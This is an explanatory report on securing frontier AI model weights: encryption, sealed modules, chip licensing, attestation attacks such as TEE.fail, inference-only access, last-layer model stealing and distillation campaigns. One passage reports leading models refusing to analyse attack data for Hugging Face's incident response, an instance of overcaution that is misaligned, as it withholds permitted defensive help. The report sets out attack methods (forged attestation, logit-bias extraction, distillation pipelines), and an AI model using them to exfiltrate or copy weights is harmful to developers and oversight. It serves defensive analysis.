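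Banks and certificate authorities already keep keys in sealed devices, but those devices contain fairly simple circuits, and the module would need something close to a full GPU. The agenda cites estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop tamper resistance against leading states. Its target of a slowdown below 10% also looks ambitious. A chip's power use can reveal the numbers it is processing. Splitting each number into random pieces can prevent this, but in neural-network designs cited by Oesch and colleagues, it raised a combined measure of chip area and delay by about five times. A module might rely on shielding instead, but nobody has yet shown that shielding is enough at this scale.

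With a hardware-locked model, the developer alters the model so that it gives correct answers only on a device that applies a secret key. A stolen copy will run elsewhere, but its answers will be wrong. Oesch and colleagues report that later researchers recovered information about the key of one such scheme, HPNN, from the locked weights and the model's answers, without reading the key from the device. This is a serious weakness because the file may leak and many models answer questions from the public. Encryption doesn't have this problem, since an encrypted file reveals almost nothing about the weights.

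Finally, a manufacturer can build the weights into a chip's circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) places this at the far end of a range of protections that begins with encrypted weights. Such a chip has no weight file to download, and nobody can fine-tune the weights to remove safeguards. Anyone who takes the chip has a working copy, but making another would mean reconstructing the weights from the circuits.

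The cost comes from manufacturing. An advanced AI chip has roughly 200 billion transistors, so storing the one-terabyte model's eight trillion bits at one transistor per bit would take about forty chips. Compression and denser storage would reduce that number, but the developer would still need new chips for each new model. The developer would also have to give the unencrypted weights to the chip's manufacturer, where they could also be stolen.

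### Chips that enforce rules and licences

Some proposals would control the chip itself, whichever model it runs. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would pair each AI chip with a secure processor that checks whether a job follows agreed rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends chip-level mechanisms such as FlexHEG. It lists measures such as limits on computing power for jobs without attestation, and "single-instance enforcement" against large hidden deployments.

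Under offline licensing, a simpler scheme, a chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid licence. A regulator or the manufacturer would sign the licence, which would expire after a set time or amount of computing. The chip could check the signature without a network connection. Owners who broke the rules would not get a renewal. Such a licence limits total use rather than the number of copies. For example, an allowance of 11,520 chip-hours would run one sixteen-chip instance for thirty days, or thirty such instances for one day.

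Encryption can restrict a model to approved chips, but those chips may be free to run anything else. Under a licensing scheme, a chip needs permission to run any model, including a stolen or downloaded one. Licensing could therefore still have some effect after a developer publishes its weights, when encryption no longer can. Licensing would not affect the many chips already in use without the mechanism.

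The owner of a licensed chip has a strong reason to disable the check, and can try to do so in private. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests memory that wipes itself if someone tampers with it, and sealed enclosures for chips, servers or whole racks. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so an enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can trigger the automatic wiping on purpose can shut the device down, which would be dangerous if a hospital or power grid depended on it.

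### Attacks on attestation in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker fits a small device between a server's processor and its main memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device cost about $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that a hobbyist could build its version for less than $1,000. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on older memory, but TEE.fail works on the type in current servers.

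The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Some of Intel's earlier processors for personal computers used a stronger method that did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up that method to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

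Most importantly, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign statements declaring that any computer was a genuine protected one. They also ran GPU work without protection and passed the attestation check by presenting an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Their targets were blockchain services and small AI tools rather than a frontier model, but a key server for a frontier model would rely on the same kinds of attestation.

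Intel has told the researchers that it cannot correct the encryption on current processors with an update. Its public response, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no fix. However, AMD has made exceptions. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that also requires physical access, and offers updates against it as an extra precaution.

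The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects the makers' defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Whether that is fair depends on who has the machine. Large cloud companies guard their buildings, and *TEE Anchor* notes that machines there are harder to attack physically. The makers' position is reasonable for a developer that trusts those guards and worries mainly about hackers, but it offers little assurance to one that chose confidential computing to avoid having to trust the building's owner.

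Some newer attacks do not require anyone to open the machine. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw called Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud company tamper with the motherboard's start-up software to read protected memory on AMD systems and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats that software as untrustworthy, so the attack is within its scope. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. These attacks are arguably worse for developers than physical ones, because securing the building does not prevent them.

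### Can attested weights still spread?

Supporters of confidential computing sometimes argue that it could make weights impossible to replicate without permission. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a more modest version. If the weights are readable only inside protected hardware, a thief has to break the same protections that keep users' questions private. The stronger conclusion needs four premises to hold together:

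- The weights never appear unencrypted outside protected hardware.
- The attestation and decryption keys stay secret.
- The key server is honest, and nobody else can change its policy.
- Nobody has an equivalent model in unencrypted form.

Jain and colleagues explain that on current GPUs, Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts data travelling between chips and controls which programs may read the GPU's memory, but leaves the contents of that memory unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too, but they list only connections between components as encrypted, which fits Jain's account better. Someone able to probe the memory directly could read the weights. This memory sits in the same package as the processor, so it should be harder to reach than the removable memory in the 2025 attacks. Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the memory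 so that a raw copy is difficult to reassemble, and say they aim to make theft harder rather than to guarantee secrecy.

The attacks on attestation weaken the premise about keys most. If a key server accepts any genuine, updated processor, a thief can buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at leisure, and use a forged statement to request the weights' decryption key, all without going near the developer's machines. A policy that names individual processors is much safer, and Chuang and colleagues report that some services are adopting one, along with checks on the machine's location.

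Even then, the thief only has to succeed once. A thousand instances of the one-terabyte model, at sixteen chips each, would occupy 2,000 servers. If each server had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack in a year, the chance of at least one success would be about 18%. The developer could stop trusting the affected processor afterwards, but the thief would still have the weights.

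A developer that runs the key server can approve as many machines as it likes, so a government that wanted to cap the number of instances would need someone else to control the server. *AI Security Priorities* notes that in current systems the hardware vendor controls the keys by default, so the vendor may have more power than either the developer or the government intended.

Tying weights to approved hardware limits who can use a model's capabilities only if no equivalent model is available elsewhere. That condition fails at once if the weights are published or if the unencrypted file was stolen earlier. Distillation, which trains another model on the original's answers, undermines it more gradually. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists protected hardware as a defence against "model extraction / distillation", but the hardware protects only the file, not the model's answers. *AI Security Priorities*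 calls distillation an open problem even for the secure weight module. It suggests giving users less detailed output, adding small random changes to it, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

Attested key release can therefore make a stolen file hard to run, but only while all four premises hold. That may be long enough for a model whose advantage lasts just months.

### A model in the customer's own building

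Some customers, such as government agencies and hospitals, cannot send their data to an outside service, so the developer has to install the model in the customers' own data centres. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's system for doing this offers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and supports confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. NVIDIA says its Blackwell chips make such deployments possible by combining speed with this protection.

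*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, an unsigned repost of a press report, describes a version of Gemini from the cloud company Cirrascale that runs with no outside network connection. Driggers, speaking for Cirrascale, says "Google doesn't own this hardware" and that either his company or the customer does. According to the report, the model disappears when the server is unplugged. That would protect it from someone who steals the server, but not from someone who attacks the server while it is running.

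The premise about keys is least reliable in this arrangement. TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. An owner already has physical access and may be able to take control of the operating system, with plenty of time and no guards to avoid. A server without a network connection can't get keys from a remote key server, so either the key server has to be in the customer's building or someone has to load the keys in advance. Both options give the developer fewer chances to notice a problem and refuse the next request.

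The protection is still useful, because without it an administrator could copy the weights with a few commands. Naskar used ordinary administrator rights to recover every weight of three small models from an unprotected Nvidia device of the kind used in robots. With the protection, a thief needs special equipment and must be willing to tamper with an expensive server. A hospital has little reason to try, and it could face a lawsuit if it did. But needing a thousand dollars of equipment would not stop a hostile intelligence service that controlled a customer or had an agent in its building. Until sealed hardware is available, a developer would be wise to send customers only models whose theft it could tolerate.

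### An insider with the original

Attestation does not stop a thief who works for the developer and can read the unencrypted original weights, because that person needs nothing from the key server. This problem is probably common. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that training a large model takes many teams, which leaves many people with access to the weights. Its first line of defence is to limit access to those who need it, for only as long as they need it.

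A developer could extend encryption to protect against insiders by training the model inside protected hardware, so that no readable copy ever exists outside it. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. RAND cited a cost of $78 million for training GPT-4. If all of that went on computing, the same overhead would add roughly $8 million to $10 million. Real training runs use thousands of GPUs across many servers, where the overhead could be higher. *AI Security Priorities* says that current work concentrates on inference and that protected training still needs development.

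Even with attested key release, an engineer who can approve software could approve a program that copies the weights out, and its attestation would be genuine. Requiring two people to approve each program would help, but researchers constantly write new code to study and change their models, so the reviewers would have a lot to check. The method can therefore protect a finished model on other people's machines well before it can protect a model from the people still building it.

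## Letting people use a model without giving them the weights

A developer that does not trust that its weights would be secure on a customer's premises can offer inference-only access. It keeps the weights and sells outputs from instances that it or a trusted cloud company runs.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why a developer might choose this arrangement for safety as well as profit. People can copy and alter a model if they have its weights, but they can also use it without seeing inside it. A developer that releases the weights cannot limit people to harmless uses. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users got no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use of the model.

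Structured access is Shevlane's term for letting people use a model under rules. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what, either by changing how the model behaves or by vetting the people who ask for access. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building their own version. Keeping the weights on the operator's machines helps with both, because users without the weights have nothing to retrain and must go through the operator each time they use the model.

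### What the operator keeps

The operator can refuse a request or send it to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set up safeguards that redirect questions on some topics, such as hacking, to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the redirected questions were harmless.

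The operator can also keep records of requests, which can reveal attacks that are visible only across many of them. For example, someone might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that one will work, and a filter that checks each request separately could miss the pattern.

An operator can correct a model's safeguards after release, whether they are too strict or too loose. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology questions by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too much legitimate work. A month earlier, Anthropic had added a filter against one technique for bypassing the safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

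Finally, the operator can restrict or end a user's access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists several steps short of a ban, including smaller quotas, a new identity check and a move to a lower tier of access. The operator can also withdraw the model from everyone.

All these powers depend on the operator recognising misuse, which is often difficult. A request to find flaws in a piece of software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or a thief.

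### What users give up

Users lose some privacy because the operator can read what they send. Starting in June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers that had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says that staff can read a conversation only if it is flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing, and that a tamper-proof log records each time staff read one.

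Anthropic later softened its data retention policy. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores the records in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that by late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

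Users can also lose access to a model they rely on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for part of June 2026 because of an American export-control order, and customers who had built products on them had to wait or switch to another model. An operator can also change a model without telling anyone. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on AI services, points out that customers receive only the provider's claims about which model answered and how many tokens it used. The survey reviewed 50 defences and found that every cryptographic or hardware protection against a dishonest provider required the provider's help to adopt.

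Users of a service also lose the ability to modify a model deeply or study it independently. Someone with the weights can retrain the model in any way or examine its internal workings, but a user of a service can do only what the operator allows. To restore some of this freedom, Shevlane suggests that the operator could retrain the model for a customer after vetting the proposed change, or run an analysis program submitted by an outside researcher. The operator could still refuse either request, which is awkward if the researcher is looking for faults that the operator would rather not publicise.

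The loss of control can matter most in an emergency. When Hugging Face was investigating its break-in of July 2026, leading American models refused to analyse data from the attack, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Soni and Singh report in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its programme for trusted security users. The case is a good argument for verifying defenders before they need help, and it shows that refusals protect little when a capable model is free to download.

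### Five grades of access

A developer does not have to give everyone the same access.

| Grade | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Anyone who opens an account | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Identity-checked customers | Applicants who show who they are and why they need it | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| A few vetted partners | Organisations the developer selects | Claude Mythos Preview |
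| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and AI agents | Anthropic's "Model 2" |
| Weights at a customer's site | Whoever the customer allows | Gemini on Cirrascale's offline server |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so the company offers it to everyone. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

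The division between the two products therefore depends largely on Anthropic running them. Someone who stole the weights would not have to apply for access to Mythos, and any safeguard that runs as a separate program would remain on Anthropic's machines.

A model can also move between grades of access quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 150 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for general release, but less than three months later it released a public version with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

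OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, with several tiers. Users who want a more capable or permissive model may have to verify their identity, make legal declarations about their work, meet basic security standards and accept closer monitoring. OpenAI argues that limiting such models to a few partners would leave most defenders worse equipped than their attackers. This is convincing for hospitals and water utilities, which criminals already attack with whatever tools they can get. But each extra organisation gives attackers more passwords to steal, so wider access works only if the checks continue after the first login.

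Installing the weights at a customer's site is the only grade of access in which the file leaves the operator's possession. Zhou and colleagues say that private deployments, in environments the customer controls or audits, are common in finance, healthcare and government. The account of Cirrascale's offline Gemini server shows that the technology exists, but it does not name any agency or company that has installed one.

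Government access to a model can be inference-only even when it resembles an installation. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) says that US citizens operate it and that approved customers can use it for work covered by ITAR, the American rules on arms exports. The agencies still reach the model through Amazon's service rather than running their own copy.

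At present, the developer mostly decides who gets which grade of access. Shevlane takes seriously the objection that this concentrates power in companies that also profit from selling access. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing the weights would not give the public a say either, because each person could use the model freely but nobody would gain influence over how others use it. His point about publication is fair, but a company's decisions will not become more accountable until an outside body has the power to overrule them.

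### What queries reveal about the weights

Inference-only access keeps the weights file from users, but a model's answers depend on its weights and so reveal some information about them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could very cheaply recover one layer of a commercial model, accurately enough to be useful to a researcher.

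The attack targets the last step of the calculation. By then the model has reduced the text so far to a list of numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a large table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden state

The hidden state might have 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens. Each answer contains 100,000 scores, but only 2,048 of them can vary independently. If an attacker collects the scores for more than 2,048 different prompts, each new set of scores will be a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent sets gives the size of the hidden state, or the model's width. Further algebra gives W, the matrix that turns the hidden state into scores, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

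No commercial service returned full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers used this to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and worked out the scores from the differences. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way takes 25,000 queries for each prompt, but short queries to small models cost very little.

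Recovering the whole table cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5, the researchers measured only the width, which cost $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the table would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission, and it confirmed that the widths were correct. The researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

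This recovers only a small part of a model. The researchers tested their method on LLaMA 65B, an open model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Its last table holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. In a trillion-parameter model with the same width and a vocabulary of 128,000, the share would be about 0.1%. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover the layer below. Earlier methods could recover entire networks, but only small ones of a simpler kind.

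Later work has mostly shown how hard it would be to go further. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the queries used in the 2024 attack. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates what it would take to remove most of the remaining uncertainty about the last layer. The queries would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The calculation afterwards would be a greater obstacle, because its running time grows with the sixth power of the width. The paper estimates that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. That figure is rough, since the method was timed only up to a width of 256, and somebody may find a faster method.

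Queries may not be enough to recover the weights below the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes a toy model in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table could change without altering any output, so no number of queries could reveal their values. This doesn't prove that the same is true of frontier models. It is also less reassuring than it seems, because a different network that gave the same answers would be just as useful to a thief. Distillation may come close to producing one without the algebra used to recover weights.

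Blocking these attacks protects a small part of a provider's weights, but it also removes one of the few ways customers had to check what they were buying. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) found that the same kind of query could show when a provider had changed its model. Finlayson and colleagues proposed using detailed probabilities to prove which model had produced an answer, but by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider that still gave access to these probabilities, and only for a few models.

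### An authorised user who resells access

Suppose a security company passes the checks for a restricted model and then sells access to people who would have failed them. It forwards their requests through its own account. Nobody has gained a copy of the weights, but the identity check has failed because the model's operator doesn't know who the company's customers are.

An operator whose customer secretly resells access is still in a much better position than if the weights had leaked. Every request passes through the operator's machines, and closing the reseller's account cuts off all its customers at once. Quotas also limit the damage, since a reseller with a thousand customers can serve only fifty at a time if its account is limited to fifty simultaneous requests.

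Finding the reseller is harder. The operator could look for traffic at all hours, or for work unrelated to the company's stated business. Stolen passwords cause a similar problem, and Anthropic says their misuse is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Storing the records with the customer may be risky here, since a dishonest customer would control the evidence. The risk depends on whether the operator's automatic checks run on the requests before the customer can delete or alter them.

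Some intermediaries are legitimate. OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security firms and similar organisations, because many of these institutions cannot run such models themselves. An operator that approves an intermediary can require it to check its own customers and pass on a separate identifier for each. A secret reseller does neither. Its customers are also at risk because, as Zhou and colleagues note, someone who buys through an intermediary cannot verify which model is answering without additional safeguards.

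### An order to exclude people the operator cannot identify

A government might order an operator to block citizens of certain countries, wherever they live. The operator of a service open to the public usually has its users' email addresses, payment details and approximate locations, but none of these establishes citizenship.

A service with 100 million users might find that the order covers 5% of them. If the operator guesses who they are from the data it has, catching 90% of them and wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else, it would correctly block 4.5 million people, miss 500,000, and lock out 1.9 million customers whom the order did not cover. A stricter test would miss fewer people but wrongly lock out more customers.

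If the operator must block everyone the order covers, it has to check every user's documents or close the service. With document checks, the public could no longer use the service without proving their identity, the operator would have to protect a large new store of passports, and some people would still get in by borrowing a friend's account. Only closing the service would work immediately and completely, but it would exclude everyone.

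Checking users' citizenship is easier for a service like GovCloud, whose operator admits only users it has verified, than for a model that other companies build products on. A person using a travel company's chatbot may not have an account with the model's operator, so the operator would have to make the travel company check its customers' citizenship too.

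## Training a rival on a model's answers

An operator that gives customers inference-only access still has to send them answers, and a rival can use those answers to train its own model. In this process, called distillation, the original model is the teacher and the rival's model is the student.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer that wants its model to get better at fixing software would first choose prompts, perhaps 50,000 descriptions of bugs, each with the relevant code and tests that a correct fix would pass. The choice of prompts matters because the model mostly learns the abilities they require.

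The developer sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the operator reveals the reasoning, the developer saves that too, so that the student can learn how to reach an answer.

Next, the developer filters what it has collected. It can run each proposed repair and discard any that fails the tests. If it asks for four repairs per fault and half of them pass, it keeps 100,000 examples. Essays and legal advice are harder to filter because no simple test can check them. A person or another model has to judge each one.

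Finally, the developer trains the student on the remaining examples. In the classic method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = − Σ p(v) × log q(v)

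Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take the text "The capital of Australia is", and treat each city as one token. The teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The loss is then 0.60, and it would fall to 0.38 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student learns the right answer and also how plausible the teacher finds each wrong one. (The original method also evens out both sets of probabilities during training, so that unlikely tokens count for more.)

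Commercial services return text without the full probabilities, as the software vendor Maxim AI's *Is AI Distillation Theft or Just How Knowledge Evolves?* notes, so a rival usually has to use a simpler loss that needs only the text:

loss = − log q(the token the teacher wrote)

If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss is 0.51, and the student learns nothing from this example about the probability the teacher gave Sydney. But if the teacher answered the same prompt many times, choosing each token according to its own probabilities, the average of the simpler loss would approach the classic loss. The teacher's text therefore contains the same information as its probabilities, but the student needs more examples to learn it.

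A teacher model can also grade the student's attempts instead of writing answers for it to imitate. The student tries each task several times, and training makes the higher-graded attempts more likely. The teacher can write the tasks too.

### The same technique with and without permission

As Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate, major AI companies routinely distill their most advanced models into smaller ones, which are cheaper to run. Many developers also distill open-weight models, often with the original developer's permission.

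The dispute is about companies that collect answers from a provider that has forbidden it, usually in terms of service that ban using the answers to build a competing model. Permitted and forbidden distillation use the same training method and much of the same data. They differ in whether the provider agreed and whether the company lied about who it was to get an account. An outright ban on distillation would therefore also restrict the developers it was meant to protect, because they use the method too.

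### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, and avoiding politically sensitive topics |
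| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

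On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named these four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, for its Kimi K2 and K3.

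According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since late 2024 and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also said that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training figure left out the cost of the data it had acquired through distillation. They were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

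None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes China's Ministry of Commerce as calling the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused the United States of double standards.

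The comparison with American companies is only partly fair because, by the ministry's own account, China's open-source models are open to companies everywhere, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude. The charge of double standards has more force when applied to how American AI companies train their own models. CyberScoop points out that artists, authors and news organisations are suing these companies for training on their work without permission.

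The evidence of large-scale collection is fairly strong. Anthropic says it traced accounts through network addresses and request data, in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers. It also says other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services. Three government agencies later made similar accusations. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. In its reply, the ministry mostly defended distillation in general and did not dispute particular accounts or numbers.

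The evidence is much weaker on how far the collected answers improved the rivals' models. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy is a judgement about the size of that improvement, which cannot be determined by counting exchanges.

### How much ability the student gains

The most useful public measurements come from DeepSeek, which was distilling its own model. In its 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason at length, the company described training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. The smaller models shown here started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models.

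| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The largest student scored close to a teacher about twenty times its size. The smallest, trained on the same examples, did little better on the science questions than random guessing among four choices. Programming scores fell most as the students got smaller. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by trial and error, without a teacher. It reached only 47.0% on the mathematics test, far below the student of the same size that learned from R1.

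The student must also have learned a lot before distillation starts. The Qwen models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same mathematics test rose from 8 questions out of 30 to 15. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the training probably improved the student's use of what it had already learned.

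*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), an earlier study, found that students trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but gained little of its underlying ability, and hardly closed the gap on tasks outside their training examples. The later results come from stronger students, from teachers that wrote out their reasoning, and mostly from subjects in which a program can check the answer, so they contradict this finding less than they seem to. A rival should therefore expect to gain more in mathematics and coding than in factual knowledge or in tasks missing from its training examples.

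Anthropic and OpenAI have since tested distillation on the kind of work their rivals want to copy. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language report on Anthropic's research, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the 500 real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%, or 43 fewer problems. OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

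These tests compare two kinds of training data. They suggest that the reasoning is valuable and that a student can do well without all of it. They don't measure how much distillation added in total, which would require comparing each student's score with its score before training.

### Why exchange counts are a poor measure

The *s1* experiment shows how little the amount of training data can matter. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their thousand questions from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training on all 59,000 gave one more correct answer on a 30-question test than training on the chosen thousand, while training on a thousand picked at random gave four fewer. Luck could account for part of these differences because the test was so short, but the benefit clearly did not grow in proportion to the data.

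An "exchange" can be anything from a one-line question to a long session in which the teacher model repairs a program, so exchange counts are hard to compare. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February list, but it used some of them to have Claude grade answers. A grade can improve the student model's training even though it adds no text to the training data. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have included many near-duplicates or failed attempts.

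Measuring the benefit would require training the same student model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once with the best data the developer could have made itself. Only the accused companies could do that for their own models.

### Hiding the reasoning

Student models learn a lot from another model's reasoning, so the main providers have concentrated on hiding it. Anthropic and OpenAI both show users less than the full reasoning text and have tried to stop people from extracting the rest.

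Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new measures have reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to a quotation in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI instead measured how often attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

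These large reductions do not mean that rivals benefit 90% or 99% less. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and its own test suggests that a student model trained on summaries instead of the full reasoning can still do well. The remaining 1% may also be enough for some purposes. One per cent of 28.8 million exchanges is 288,000, nearly twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

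Some evidence comes from outside the two companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, the safeguards have slowed a rival, which matters more than any count of tokens. But the claim has only one source, and the same person expected new American limits on computing power to delay the model further.

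Measures against copying also inconvenience honest users. Anthropic's preserved thinking measure, for example, prevents customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning, and some developers have had to change their software to work with it. Anthropic first applied it only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, but now applies it to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through its programming interface.

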